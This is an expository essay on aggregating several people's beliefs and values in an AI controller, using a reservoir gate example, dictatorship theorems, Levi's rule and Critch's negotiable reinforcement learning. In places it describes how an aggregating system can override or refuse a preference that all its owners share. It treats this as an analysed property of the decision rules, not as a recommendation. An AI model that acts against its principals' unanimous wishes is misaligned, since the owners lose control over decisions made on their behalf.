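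|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 36% | 4% | 60% | 40% |
| Ben | 2% | 18% | 80% | 20% |
| Linear pooling | 19% | 11% | 70% | 30% |
| Geometric pooling | 9.8% | 9.8% | 80.3% | 19.7% |

The geometric forecast falls below both owners' forecasts, though neither has changed their mind about how likely a storm is. The linear forecast stays at 30%.

Dietrich replies that linear pooling isn't really stable either, because people who start to consider new possibilities often revise their old probabilities too, which changes any average of them. He adds that an ideal agent would always use the most detailed list of states. This is a good defence for a theory of ideal groups, but it is less help to the designer of the gate controller. The designer has to write some list, and can change the forecast by adding a state to it, without consulting either owner.

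### Choosing the weights

The theorem of Gilboa and colleagues allows the weights to differ from profile to profile. If there are at least as many people in the group as outcomes, any utility function can usually be written as a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, so the theorem doesn't restrict the group's values.

Brandl fixes the weights by adding conditions that connect different profiles. The most important one applies when a person who was indifferent between all acts forms preferences. If the group was indifferent between two acts, and this person comes to prefer one of them while using the same probabilities for their outcomes as the group did, the group must then prefer that act too. Another condition limits the influence of redundant options, as in the derivation of relative utilitarianism, and a third prevents anyone from imposing their belief on the group. Together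 with continuity, equal treatment, and the requirement that the group be indifferent if everyone is, these conditions lead to a single rule, which averages everyone's beliefs equally and adds up their utilities on the 0-to-1 scale of relative utilitarianism. The proof needs at least three people and four outcomes, and it excludes cases in which everyone's values are identical or exactly opposed.

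Under this rule, the designer chooses only the list of outcomes that sets the scale. But the rule uses linear pooling, so it has the same problems with new information and with private information.

Pivato and Tchouante think that one theorem shouldn't settle both how to combine people's values and how to combine their beliefs. Combining people's interests is an ethical problem, while forming an accurate belief is a problem about evidence, and the best way to form one varies from case to case. They therefore look for a condition that determines how to combine values but not beliefs.

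Pivato and Tchouante use an idea from Henri Poincaré about why people agree on the odds at roulette even though nobody can calculate where the ball will land. Ada and Ben may disagree about how much rain will fall tonight. But if the amount is written in millimetres to many decimal places, both will think a digit far along is about equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. An act that gives a harvest if that digit is from 0 to 5, and a flood otherwise, is then nearly a lottery with a 60% chance of a harvest. The further along the digit is, the closer their probabilities get to 60%. They call this almost-objective uncertainty.

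Their condition applies only to preferences that everyone has in the limit, as the acts depend on later and later digits, and it requires that the group not have the opposite preference. If everyone ranks at least one pair of lotteries the same way, the group meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with no negative weights. The group's belief can be anything. The result also covers many people who don't have exact probabilities.

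News has almost no effect on people's probabilities for distant digits. If Ada learns that at least 10 millimetres will fall, hers stay about the same, so private information can't create a misleading agreement of this kind.

Pivato and Tchouante offer a second, optional condition for beliefs, which covers bets between two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way. When people have exact probabilities, it requires the group's belief to be a weighted average of theirs. But the bets on the horses also have just two outcomes, so adding this condition brings back that problem.

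| Result | Agreements the group must respect | What is left open about its belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gilboa and colleagues | Those about options with agreed probabilities | The weights in a linear average, at every profile |
| Dietrich | Those among people with identical beliefs | The weights in a geometric average, which can't depend on anyone's forecast |
| Brandl | Those about options with agreed probabilities, plus conditions across profiles | Nothing |
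| Pivato and Tchouante, first condition only | Those about almost-objective gambles | Everything |

The last row matters most if the system can forecast better than its owners. Suppose it has good evidence that the chance of a storm is 60%. Any average of the owners' forecasts lies between 20% and 40%, and if the system used such an average and weighted their values equally, it would hold the water. At 60%, releasing the water scores 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 60 = 144 and holding it scores 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 200 = 110, so the system would release it. Both owners' values still count, but the system doesn't have to average in forecasts that it has reason to think are wrong.

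### Should an expert's forecast count for more?

If the system relies on its owners' forecasts, it can give each owner one weight for beliefs and another for values. Dietrich's theorem allows this, and so does Brandl's if we drop the condition of equal treatment.

Suppose Ada is a meteorologist who now puts the chance of a storm at 60%, while Ben still says 20%. Their values count equally.

| Ada's share of the belief weight | Group forecast | Release | Hold |
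|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 40% | 116 | 140 |
| Three quarters | 50% | 130 | 125 |

The extra weight on Ada's forecast changes the decision. It seems right to allow this, because Ada knows more about storms than Ben does but has no special knowledge of how much Ben should mind a drought.

In practice, the two weights are harder to keep separate. Ada prefers release, so she has a reason to exaggerate her forecast. If she has three quarters of the belief weight and reports 100%, the group forecast rises to 80%, and the weight given to her expertise also gives her values more influence. The theorems don't address this because they take beliefs as given.

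These results also don't determine who should set the weights. The owners can each work out which weights would favour the decision they want, so they should agree on the weights before anyone makes a forecast. Dietrich's conditions support setting the belief weights in advance, because they don't allow those weights to change when someone's forecast does. This rules out, for example, a system that gives less weight to whichever forecast is furthest from the others.

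A single belief weight per person is also too crude when people know about different things. Suppose Ada is the expert on storms and Ben on the levee that protects the valley.

| | Storm | Levee breaks if there is a storm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Ben | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Trusting each on their own subject | 40% | 80% | 32% |

Both owners think there is a 16% chance that a storm will break the levee, so the restricted Pareto condition requires the group to assign the same probability. But a sensible person who asked each expert about their own subject would conclude that the chance is twice as high. Geometric pooling with equal weights gives only about 17%. This is a strong reason to follow Pivato and Tchouante in treating the forecast as a separate problem.

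### Deals that a shared forecast could justify

The restricted condition covers few agreements, since people rarely have exactly the same probabilities. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa and colleagues propose a test that more agreements can pass. One option dominates another if everyone affected prefers it and there is a single belief that, if they all held it, would lead all of them to prefer it.

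Their example is a computer scientist, Agnes, who needs $1 million to start a company. If it succeeds it will make $10 million, and if it fails the money is lost. Agnes thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at 30% but is willing to provide the money for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. The deal doesn't depend on the difference in their beliefs, because Barry would accept it at any probability above one sixth, including Agnes's 90%.

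The grazing contract fails the test because no single forecast would lead both owners to want it. The gate controller could work this out from the owners' utilities without knowing their forecasts. This is useful in practice because Gilboa and colleagues think people's utilities are often easier to observe than their beliefs.

But the test can be lenient. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the cautious man wants to fight if his chance of winning is above five sixths, and the reckless man wants to fight if he has any chance at all. A shared belief that the cautious man has a 90% chance would satisfy both, so the duel passes, even though the reckless man puts that chance at 15%. A stricter test would require that everyone still agree no matter whose belief they all adopted. Agnes and Barry's deal passes that test too, but the duel fails it, because the cautious man wouldn't fight if he shared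 the reckless man's belief.

Gilboa and Samuelson suggest in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the original test may also be too narrow when people can't settle on exact probabilities. Every version of the test only checks whether an agreement deserves respect, so none gives the system a forecast or a way to decide what to do when people disagree.

### The price of a single belief

Every rule that combines the owners' values and acts on a single forecast will sometimes go against a preference they share. Before the news about the weapon, the two men expected to gain 0.10 and 0.85 from the duel, but the group opposed it under both linear and geometric averaging.

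Dietrich conjectures that a group can both update properly and meet the restricted Pareto condition only if one fixed person supplies its belief. This would be less extreme than autocracy, because the others could still influence the group's values. But if he is right, a group that lets several people influence its forecast would have to give up one of the two requirements.

When people's values are similar, a system that averages beliefs and values separately can go against a unanimous preference only by a small margin. Nascimento considers a group in which everyone's utilities are close to one member's. Suppose they are all within 2 points of Ada's on a 0 to 100 scale, and the system uses Ada's values with a linear average of everyone's beliefs. Its score for any act is then within 2 points of the average of the members' own expected utilities. If everyone prefers one act to another, the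 system may still score the preferred act lower, but by at most 4 points.

Ada and Ben don't have this protection because they differ by 60 points about a drought and 50 about a flood. They should know before they give the system control of the gates that it may refuse something they both ask for.

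## Letting the system leave some options unranked

The dictatorship results for people with different beliefs and values assume that, for any two acts, the group either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Ada and Ben could drop that assumption and let the gate controller leave some pairs of acts unranked.

One way to let the system leave options unranked is to give it a set of pairs, each containing a belief and a utility function. The system ranks one act above another only if every pair in the set gives the first act a higher expected utility. Suppose the set contains only Ada's pair (a 40% chance of a storm and Ada's values) and Ben's. Both owners rank release and hold above holding the water with the pumps off, so the system does too. It leaves release and hold unranked because release has the higher expected utility on Ada's pair (76 to 60), while hold has the higher one on Ben's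 (90 to 20).

Neither owner is a dictator any longer, and both influence the system's ranking. The ranking is transitive and follows every strict preference the owners share. But it only records what they agree on, so it doesn't help with the decision they disagree about.

If release became worth 1 point more to each owner, its scores would rise to 77 and 21, but it would still be unranked against hold. If the two options had been equally good to begin with, that small improvement would have made release better.

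### Which beliefs go with which values

The philosopher Isaac Levi wanted a larger set. He thought that individuals and groups should meet the same standard of rationality, and that either can be undecided about facts and values. Seidenfeld explains in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* that two people who disagree can form a neutral group, whose set of beliefs includes both people's beliefs and everything in between. The group's set of utility functions is formed the same way, and Levi paired every belief with every utility function. For Ada and Ben, this pairs every chance of a storm from 20% to 40% with every weighted average of their utilities.

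Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish would keep only the pairs that respect every preference the two people share. If the two differ only about facts or only about values, these pairs are exactly the weighted averages Levi would allow, as he notes in *Pareto unanimity and consensus* (1997). If they differ about both, the theorem about Dick and Jane leaves only their own two pairs.

For example, both owners expect to gain 0.2 from the grazing contract, but Ada's values with Ben's forecast give −0.4, and Ben's values with Ada's forecast give −0.6. Levi's set includes these mixed pairs, so his system leaves the contract unranked against having no contract. It can't rank the contract lower, because the set also includes the owners' own pairs, which favor the contract. Levi's rule can therefore fail to follow a shared preference, but it never reverses one.

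Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish objected to this with a second group. Tom has Dick's belief and Jane's values, and Mary has Jane's belief and Dick's values. Here are their expected utilities for g and the improved version of f:

| Person | Probability of E | Utility of the middle reward | Improved f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0495 | 0.0395 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1305 | 0.1205 |
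| Tom | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0735 | 0.0935 |
| Mary | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0585 | 0.0785 |

Dick and Jane both want f, and Tom and Mary both want g. But the two groups contain the same beliefs and the same values, so Levi's rule gives them the same set and leaves f and g unranked for both. The shared preferences depend on who believes what, and the rule discards that information.

Levi (1999), in *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value*, traced the dispute to how far beliefs and values can be separated. The table also gives an argument for his side. If Dick adopted Jane's belief and kept his own values, he would have Mary's preferences, and if Jane did the same with Dick's belief, she would have Tom's. Each would then want g, so their agreement on f is again spurious unanimity, because it depends on neither accepting the other's view of the facts. Levi's rule makes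 sense for a group that is still investigating whether E will happen, but it is harder to defend if Dick and Jane have finished investigating and are deciding about their own affairs.

Hild (2001), in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, found a different problem with mixing beliefs and values. His example is a group of directors who are considering a factory in Europe. Suppose there are two directors, and building the factory is worth 1 to each, compared with 0 for not building it. If nobody mentions anything uncertain, swapping beliefs makes no difference, and all four combinations of belief and values favour building. Now suppose a more detailed description includes the exchange rate:

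| Director | Chance that the euro rises | Value if it rises | Value if it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Second | 20% | −3 | 2 | 1 |

Neither director has changed their mind about the factory, but each would now expect −2 from it if they held the other's belief. Levi's rule used to favour the factory and now leaves the question open. The sum of all four evaluations falls from +4 to −2, so a rule that adds them up now rejects the factory.

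Hild proved that a rule of this kind can be stable under more detailed descriptions only if it ignores the swapped evaluations. Under further conditions, the group's choice can keep reversing forever as the description becomes more detailed. He reports similar results for rules that combine beliefs and values separately. The more detailed description may be better because it exposes a disagreement that the first one hid, but there may always be a still more detailed one, so a designer needs some reason to stop.

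Levi also needed a way to choose from a menu of options. He called an option E-admissible if at least one pair in the set makes it the best one available. An option can fail this test even if no other option beats it. Suppose a half release now guarantees a small harvest, worth 75 to Ada and 85 to Ben:

| Pair | Release | Half | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's | 76 | 75 | 60 |
| Ben's | 20 | 85 | 90 |
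| Average belief (30%) and average values | 51 | 80 | 77.5 |

If the set contains only the owners' own pairs, half isn't E-admissible, because no owner ranks it first. Levi's larger set also includes the pair in the bottom row, under which half is best. So his test excludes an obvious compromise when we use the smaller set, although that set better protects the owners' shared preferences. A designer who wants to protect those preferences and still allow the compromise could use the smaller set and reject an option only if another one beats it on every pair. Half would then remain, but so would release and hold.

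### People who are unsure of their own beliefs

Few people can give an exact probability for a storm. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, studied people who consider a range of probabilities plausible, and who prefer one act to another only if it is better at every probability in the range. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many people and states.
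- Each person, and the group, has one utility function and a closed, convex set of beliefs, meaning one that includes its endpoints and everything between any two of its members.
- For each person, there is a pair of outcomes on which that person has a strict preference and everyone else is indifferent.

The group then respects every unanimous preference if and only if two conditions hold. First, its utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. Second, everyone with a positive weight finds every belief in the group's set plausible.

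In their example, the French government puts the chance of 4°C of global warming under some policy between 10% and 50%, and the British government puts it between 40% and 60%. The European Commission must then use only probabilities from 40% to 50%. Suppose it also considered 55% plausible and had to compare a payment to France if the warming happens with a 52% chance of the same payment. France prefers the 52% chance at every probability it considers plausible, and Britain doesn't care, so the Commission must rank the 52% chance at least as high. But at 55%, the payment that depends on warming is better for France, so the Commission can keep that probability only by giving France's interests no weight.

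If the two ranges don't overlap, the Commission has to ignore one of the governments. An exact belief is a range containing only one number, so Ada's 40% and Ben's 20% don't overlap. One of them is therefore a dictator again, even though the theorem allows the system to leave acts unranked.

The set containing both owners' pairs avoided this result because it had two utility functions. Danan and colleagues give the group only one utility function, so the group can be undecided about facts but not about values. Ada and Ben's system has to be undecided about both facts and values to avoid dictatorship while respecting every shared preference.

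Under the theorem, less flexible people also get more influence. If Ada insists on exactly 40% and Ben accepts anything from 20% to 60%, a system that gives Ada any weight must use 40%.

Perhaps the problem is that these ranges have sharp edges, so that a probability is either plausible or excluded. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, let plausibility vary by degrees. Each person gives every probability p a penalty c(p), which is zero for the most plausible ones and higher for the rest. The person likes f at least as much as g if, for every p:

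expected utility of f at p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g at p

Implausible probabilities have less influence on the comparison because their high penalty makes the condition easy to meet. Nakamura assumed that the group's preferences have the same form as its members', that utilities have no upper or lower limit, and that for each person there is a pair of outcomes between which only that person has a preference. Under these assumptions, if the group respects every unanimous preference, its most plausible beliefs must also be most plausible to everyone with a positive weight.

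This makes the problem worse. Suppose Ada finds 40% most plausible, Ben finds 39%, and each gives the other's figure a tiny penalty. The system must still ignore one of them. Preferences of this kind can also be intransitive, because the penalty lets f fall slightly short of g and g slightly short of h, but f may then fall too far short of h.

In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura consider a condition called Pareto*, under which the group must not rank x at least as high as y if nobody in it does. Someone might decline to rank x that high because they prefer y or because they can't decide.

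They keep Danan and colleagues' main assumptions and prove that a group can meet this condition in only two ways. In both, the group's utility function is a weighted sum.

- Everyone with a positive weight has the same single, exact belief, and the group's set includes it.
- Only one person has a positive weight, and the group's set includes all of that person's beliefs.

So even if everyone has the same range of beliefs, one person's values must decide everything unless that range is a single number. In the paper's example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, both put the chance of state A between 20% and 80%, and both value the status quo at 0.

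| | Reform in state A | Reform in state B | Expected value if A is 20% likely | Expected value if A is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | −70 | −50 | 10 |
| Bob | −70 | 30 | 10 | −50 |
| Average | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

Each politician can think of a plausible probability at which reform would be better than the status quo, so neither ranks the status quo at least as high as reform. Pareto* therefore forbids the group to rank it that high. But reform's value, averaged across the two politicians, is −20 in both states, so a group that weights them equally must prefer the status quo. This is a good reason to reject Pareto*, since Ann and Bob agree only that reform might help, and they have opposite cases in mind.

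### What weaker conditions recover

These results become less severe if the group has to respect agreement only where people's tastes don't conflict. Danan and colleagues apply their condition only to acts whose outcomes everyone values in the same way, apart from the choice of zero and unit. They also replace the assumption about diverse tastes with the weaker assumption that everyone strictly ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way. The group's utility function must still be a weighted sum, but its beliefs can now be any weighted averages of beliefs that its members find plausible. The Commission could use any probabilities from 10% to 60%, even if France's range were only 10% to 30%.

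A group that uses all of this wider range follows a rule that Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong proposed in 2014 for people whose beliefs may be distorted. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) points out that their rule leaves some policies unranked, because it ranks one policy above another only if that policy is better under every plausible belief.

This can settle the original question about the reservoir. With equal weights, holding the water beats releasing it by 170 to 88 if the chance of a storm is 20% and by 140 to 116 if it is 40%, so holding wins throughout the range. But the owners' combined gain from the grazing contract is negative at every forecast in the range, so the system will also rank having no contract above having it. This method can therefore reverse a shared preference, which Levi's rule cannot do.

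The weaker condition also lets the group discard most of its members' beliefs. Suppose Ann puts the chance of state A between 60% and 80%, and Bob puts it between 20% and 30%. Reform is now worth 30 to both of them in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worthwhile only if A is more than 70% likely. Neither would rank reform at least as high as the status quo, but a group that used only Ann's 80% would rank reform higher.

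*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* prevents this by applying Pareto* only where tastes agree. If we pick one plausible belief from each person, the group must have at least one belief that is a weighted average of those we picked. Here, a single forecast anywhere from 30% to 60% meets that requirement. If the two restricted conditions hold and everyone has the same set of beliefs, the group must have that set too. Neither condition requires a dictator.

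*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) proves a similar result for lotteries, where people agree about the probabilities but are unsure of their own values. Each person has a set of utility functions, and so does the group. If there is at least one pair of outcomes that all the members' functions rank the same way, the full version of Pareto* holds exactly when, for every way of picking one function from each person, the group has a function that is a weighted sum of those picked. If both owners think a drought could be worth either 50 or 70, and otherwise have the same values, the system has to keep both figures.

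They also consider a much weaker requirement, that the group never rank a lottery at least as high as one that everyone strictly prefers to it. To meet this requirement, only one of the group's utility functions has to be a weighted sum of functions picked from its members' sets. The group could then leave many lotteries unranked even where its members agree on the ranking.

### When the system has to act

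Suppose release and hold are the only options. The gates will be either open or closed when the storm arrives, so a system that leaves the two options unranked still needs a default. The table gives each owner's expected utility on that owner's original scale.

| Default | Action | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo, gates closed | hold | 60 | 90 |
| Keep the status quo, gates open | release | 76 | 20 |
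| Defer to Ada | release | 76 | 20 |
| Defer to Ben | hold | 60 | 90 |
| Play safe, original scales | hold | 60 | 90 |
| Play safe, after adding 60 to Ben's utilities | release | 76 | 20 |
| Flip a coin | either | 68 | 55 |

Keeping the status quo favours whoever likes the gates as they are. If they are closed, Ben can keep them closed by preventing the system from ranking the two options, for example by saying that he can't rule out any forecast.

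This default does have one advantage. A system that chooses freely between unranked options might switch from an improved release to hold, and later from hold to the original release. Neither switch goes against its ranking, but together they leave both owners worse off. A system that switches only to a better option avoids this.

If the system defers to people, whoever answers makes the decision. If it asks both owners, they will repeat the disagreement that made it ask, and the gates will stay where they are while it waits. Asking is more useful when there is time to learn something. According to Seidenfeld, Levi thought that two people with contradictory beliefs who respect each other's opinions should both retreat to a position that leaves the question open, then look for new evidence together. Ada and Ben could do this if the storm were three days away and a better forecast were due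 tomorrow.

What counts as playing safe depends on what the system is unsure about. If it is unsure whose values to use, it might score each act by the lower of the owners' expected utilities. The result again depends on an arbitrary choice of zero, so whoever sets the scale can decide it. Hold wins by 60 to 20, but release wins by 76 to 60 if we add 60 to all of Ben's utilities.

If the owners have agreed on how to combine their values, the system can be cautious about beliefs alone. In *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion*, Li (2022) studied a planner who has a set of reasonable beliefs and scores each act by its lowest expected utility across a possibly different set of beliefs. Li's condition requires the planner to rank act f above act g if, at some reasonable belief, g gives every person less expected utility than f gives them at any reasonable belief. If everyone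 strictly ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way, the planner meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' and it scores acts across the whole set of reasonable beliefs.

The theorem doesn't determine which beliefs are reasonable. Li mentions several possibilities, including the beliefs that everyone accepts and the beliefs that anyone accepts. Suppose Ada considers a 20% to 60% chance of a storm plausible, Ben considers 10% to 25% plausible, and the half release is available again. With equal weights, the half release always scores 75 + 85 = 160, more than release can score at any probability in these ranges.

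| Beliefs the system uses | Range | Worst score for half | Worst score for hold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those both owners accept | 20% to 25% | 160 | 162.5 | hold |
| Those either owner accepts | 10% to 60% | 160 | 110 | half |

Ben prefers hold at every probability in his range, while Ada prefers half whenever the chance of a storm is above 25%. The narrow range therefore suits Ben and the wide one suits Ada. With the wide range, a single alarming forecast can determine the decision, no matter how many people reject it.

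The system can consider the best case as well as the worst. Danan and colleagues prove that any way of filling in the missing rankings that is transitive and meets a mild continuity condition amounts to scoring each act by a mixture of its worst and best expected utilities. In the wide range, hold's expected utility runs from 110 to 185, so half wins if the worst case gets more than a third of the weight. The theorem allows that weight to differ from one act to another, so a designer could settle any single unranked comparison either way and describe the result as caution. Fixing the same weight for every act in advance would prevent this.

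A coin flip doesn't favour either owner in advance, but like a random dictatorship, it can miss a compromise that both prefer. If the system applies Levi's test to the owners' own two pairs, it will discard the half option and flip a coin between release and hold. Ada expects 68 from the flip and Ben expects 55, whereas the half option would give them 75 and 85. Before it picks at random, the system should check whether there is an available option that everyone prefers to the lottery.

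## Letting each party's weight depend on its predictions

Adding up each owner's own expected utility settles every choice, including the one between release and hold, without going against any preference the owners share. So far we have applied that sum only to single decisions, but a system that Ada and Ben own together could run for years and see which of them was right about the weather. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that if no other plan would be better for both owners, the system's plan must give more weight over time to the values of whichever owner predicts better. Critch and Russell present the same theorem in *Servant of Many Masters*.

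### The theorem

A policy specifies what the system will do after every possible series of observations and actions. The principals choose it before the system starts. Each principal has a utility function and a model of the world, which gives probabilities for what the system will observe after each action. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives every principal a higher expected utility, calculated with that principal's own model.

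According to the theorem, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, neither negative and not both zero, such that at every step the system takes the action that maximizes this sum:

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × EU₁(action) + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × EU₂(action)

P₁ is the probability that the first principal's model assigned to everything the system has observed, given the actions the system took. EU₁ is the first principal's expected utility from the action, calculated from their own updated beliefs. This utility includes all later consequences, which depend on what the system will do next, so we have to work backward from the last step. The same result holds for more than two principals.

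The proof starts with the map from Harsanyi's theorem, except that each point now represents a policy. The system can choose between two policies at random before it starts, so every point on the line between two available points is also available. As before, if no available point is better for both owners than the chosen one, a straight line through the chosen point gives the starting weights, and the chosen policy maximizes w₁ × Ada's expected utility + w₂ × Ben's.

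Suppose a weighted coin lands on Ada's side with probability w₁ and on Ben's with probability w₂. Whichever side it lands on, the world works as that person thinks and only that person's utility counts. For an agent who can't see the coin, the expected utility of any policy is exactly the weighted sum above. The Pareto-optimal policies are therefore the ones that would be best for this agent.

The agent can learn about the coin from what it observes. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the probability of each side by the probability that the corresponding owner's model gave to the observations. It then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the owners' new weights. For example, if Ada gives a storm a 40% chance and Ben gives it 20%, a storm doubles Ada's weight relative to Ben's. If no storm comes, her relative weight falls to three quarters (60/80) of what it was.

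If the owners have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor at every step, so their ratio stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. It can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. Both value no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

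Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives all of it to Alice when it is red and all of it to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. With equal starting weights, the theorem leads to this second policy:

| Colour | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Score for all to Alice | Score for half each | Score for all to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
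| Green | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

A robot with fixed weights can't give both Alice and Bob an expected 27. If Alice has less than a third of the weight, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever the colour. If she has between one third and two thirds, it splits the cake, and if she has more than two thirds, it gives her all of it. At exactly one third, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour, but Alice would still never get more than half.

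Fixed weights would also make the robot abandon a plan that its owners had chosen. If it accepted the bet, saw a red cake, and still weighted Alice and Bob equally, it would split the cake, even though both had wanted Alice to get all of it in this case. Letting the weights change keeps the robot to the plan.

The robot doesn't bet on every disagreement. The second half of the cake is worth only 10, so a bet is worth the risk only at good odds. Suppose the robot sees some coloured signs before it cuts the cake. Alice thinks each sign has a 60% chance of being red, Bob thinks 40%, and both think the colours are independent.

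| Signs | Alice's weight | Score for all to Alice | Score for half each | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One red | 0.60 | 18 | 20 | split |
| Two red | 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69 | 20.8 | 20 | all to Alice |

Alice's weight is still below the two-thirds threshold after one red sign and just above it after two. If the robot always waits for two signs, Alice has, by her own estimate, a 36% chance of the whole cake, a 48% chance of half and a 16% chance of nothing. She expects 20.4, and so does Bob, so this policy is slightly better for both than always splitting.

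### Why the dictatorship theorems don't apply

The imaginary coin gives the system a single belief and a single utility function. But the states now include how the coin landed, and an outcome's value depends on that. A drought is worth 60 if the coin landed on Ada's side and 0 if it landed on Ben's. The dictatorship theorems assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state, so they don't rule out a state-dependent utility function like this one.

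Neither owner believes in the coin, which Critch describes as a fiction that links "is" to "ought". In this fiction, either Ada's model is true and the system ought to serve Ada's values, or Ben's model is true and it ought to serve Ben's. Many people would say that this confuses factual questions with moral ones, since the weather can't show whose values are right. Critch suggests that a person torn between several outlooks who updated this way might feel as if they were finding the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

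Even with this escape, the system can prefer an act whose outcome it ranks lower in every state that Ada and Ben recognize, as happened with the one-off sum. The states they recognize don't include the coin.

### How the better forecaster takes control

Suppose the gate controller makes a separate decision every week. Ada is certain that the chance of a storm is 40% each week, Ben is certain that it is 20%, and neither ever revises that figure. With equal starting weights, hold beats release by 150 to 96. Compared with hold, release gains Ada 16 and loses Ben 70, so the system switches to release once Ada's weight is more than about 4.4 times Ben's.

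If there are eight storms in the first 20 weeks, Ada's weight rises to 2⁸ × 0.75¹² ≈ 8.1 times Ben's, and the system starts to release the water. If there are 20 storms in 50 weeks, her weight rises to about 187 times Ben's. The system would then accept a small loss for Ada only if it expected a very large benefit to Ben.

The weather gave everyone a reason to accept Ada's forecast, but the system also gave her values priority. If it had used her 40% forecast for both owners and kept their weights equal, it would have continued to hold the water, as Ben wanted, by 140 to 116. Ben loses the decision because his worse predictions reduced the weight on his values.

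Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple system of this kind that moved around a grid of simulated ice with two goals. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20% chance of taking it to the wrong square.

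In a world where moves always succeeded, the system first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes, that weight had grown about sixfold, and the system turned toward goal 1. When the researchers put the same system on slippery ice, its first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell permanently to zero.

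The researchers also estimated how the losing principal would have judged the system's prospects at each step. In the first world, the second principal would have remained optimistic until the system turned, because they believed the ice was slippery and so expected a slip soon, and one slip would have given them complete control. A principal can therefore lose most of their influence without seeing any reason to worry.

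Only predictions about what the system observes affect the weights. If Ada and Ben disagree about whether the fish in the reservoir feel pain, and nothing the system sees is more likely under one view than the other, neither will gain influence from being right.

### Does predicting well earn the right to more influence?

The best argument for shifting the weights is that both principals wanted it. In the comments on *Complete Class*, its author imagines a libertarian asking what right we have to stop people from betting away their influence. People would also look for ways around a rule against such bets.

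But their agreement is spurious unanimity. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet gives one person 30 and the other nothing, for a total of 30. Splitting the cake gives a total of 40. Alice and Bob accept the bet because their expectations add up to 54, which no division of the cake can provide. Their agreement may be a reason to let them bet, but it isn't evidence that betting is better for them.

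Good predictions can also be a matter of luck. Suppose each coloured sign is equally likely to be red or green. Alice's 60% and Bob's 40% are then equally inaccurate. But after 100 signs, one colour will typically be ahead by about eight, which gives one of them about 26 times the other's weight.

On the podcast AXRP, Filan (2020) asked Critch why Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to people with different beliefs. Critch instead explained why someone might use his rule. He said that he didn't mean his theorem as a recommendation, and that the process it describes could lead to many bad outcomes. In his worst-case scenario, someone would simply implement the formula, a group of people would sign up because each expected to do well, and those with false beliefs would suffer for it.

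Critch studied Pareto-optimal policies because they make cooperation more likely. Each party has a fallback, what it will do if negotiations fail. If a proposed policy misses a chance to make one party better off without making the others worse off, that party may prefer its fallback and walk away unnecessarily. For two countries negotiating over a powerful AI system, the fallback could be an arms race. Critch concluded that fairness and cooperation trade off against each other, and he did not claim to know the right balance.

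Filan compared the rule to the stock market, which also rewards people who know more and which many people accept. Critch answered that not everyone accepts it, and mentioned the Occupy Wall Street protests. He worried that people who can afford the best forecasts would keep using their winnings to gain more control. Education and access to information would then affect whose values the system served, which is hard to defend as fair.

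*Complete Class* compares the rule with the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for "futarchy", under which people vote on values and bet money on beliefs. Someone who loses a bet in a futarchy has less money but keeps a full vote. In Critch's system, people bet their votes. Allowing these extra bets can be better for everyone by their own forecasts, but the essay calls the system "rather harsh". It suggests that people probably wouldn't bet everything, and that the winners might still want to look after the losers.

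A designer could also set a minimum weight. If neither Alice's weight nor Bob's could fall below 40%, the robot would always split the cake. Each of them would then expect 20 instead of 27, so both would object to the minimum in advance. But the minimum would raise their total utility from 30 to 40, whatever the colour.

Ada's record is a good reason to trust her forecasts, but it isn't evidence of how much a drought matters to Ben. The case for giving Ada's values more weight therefore has to rest on Ben's consent, so it matters whether he understood what he was agreeing to and whether he could refuse.

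### What people gain by misreporting their beliefs

The theorem assumes the principals' beliefs are known. In practice, the system has to ask for them or infer them, and people may benefit from giving false answers. Critch lists this among the problems a theory of negotiation would have to solve, along with the temptation to exaggerate how good one's fallback is.

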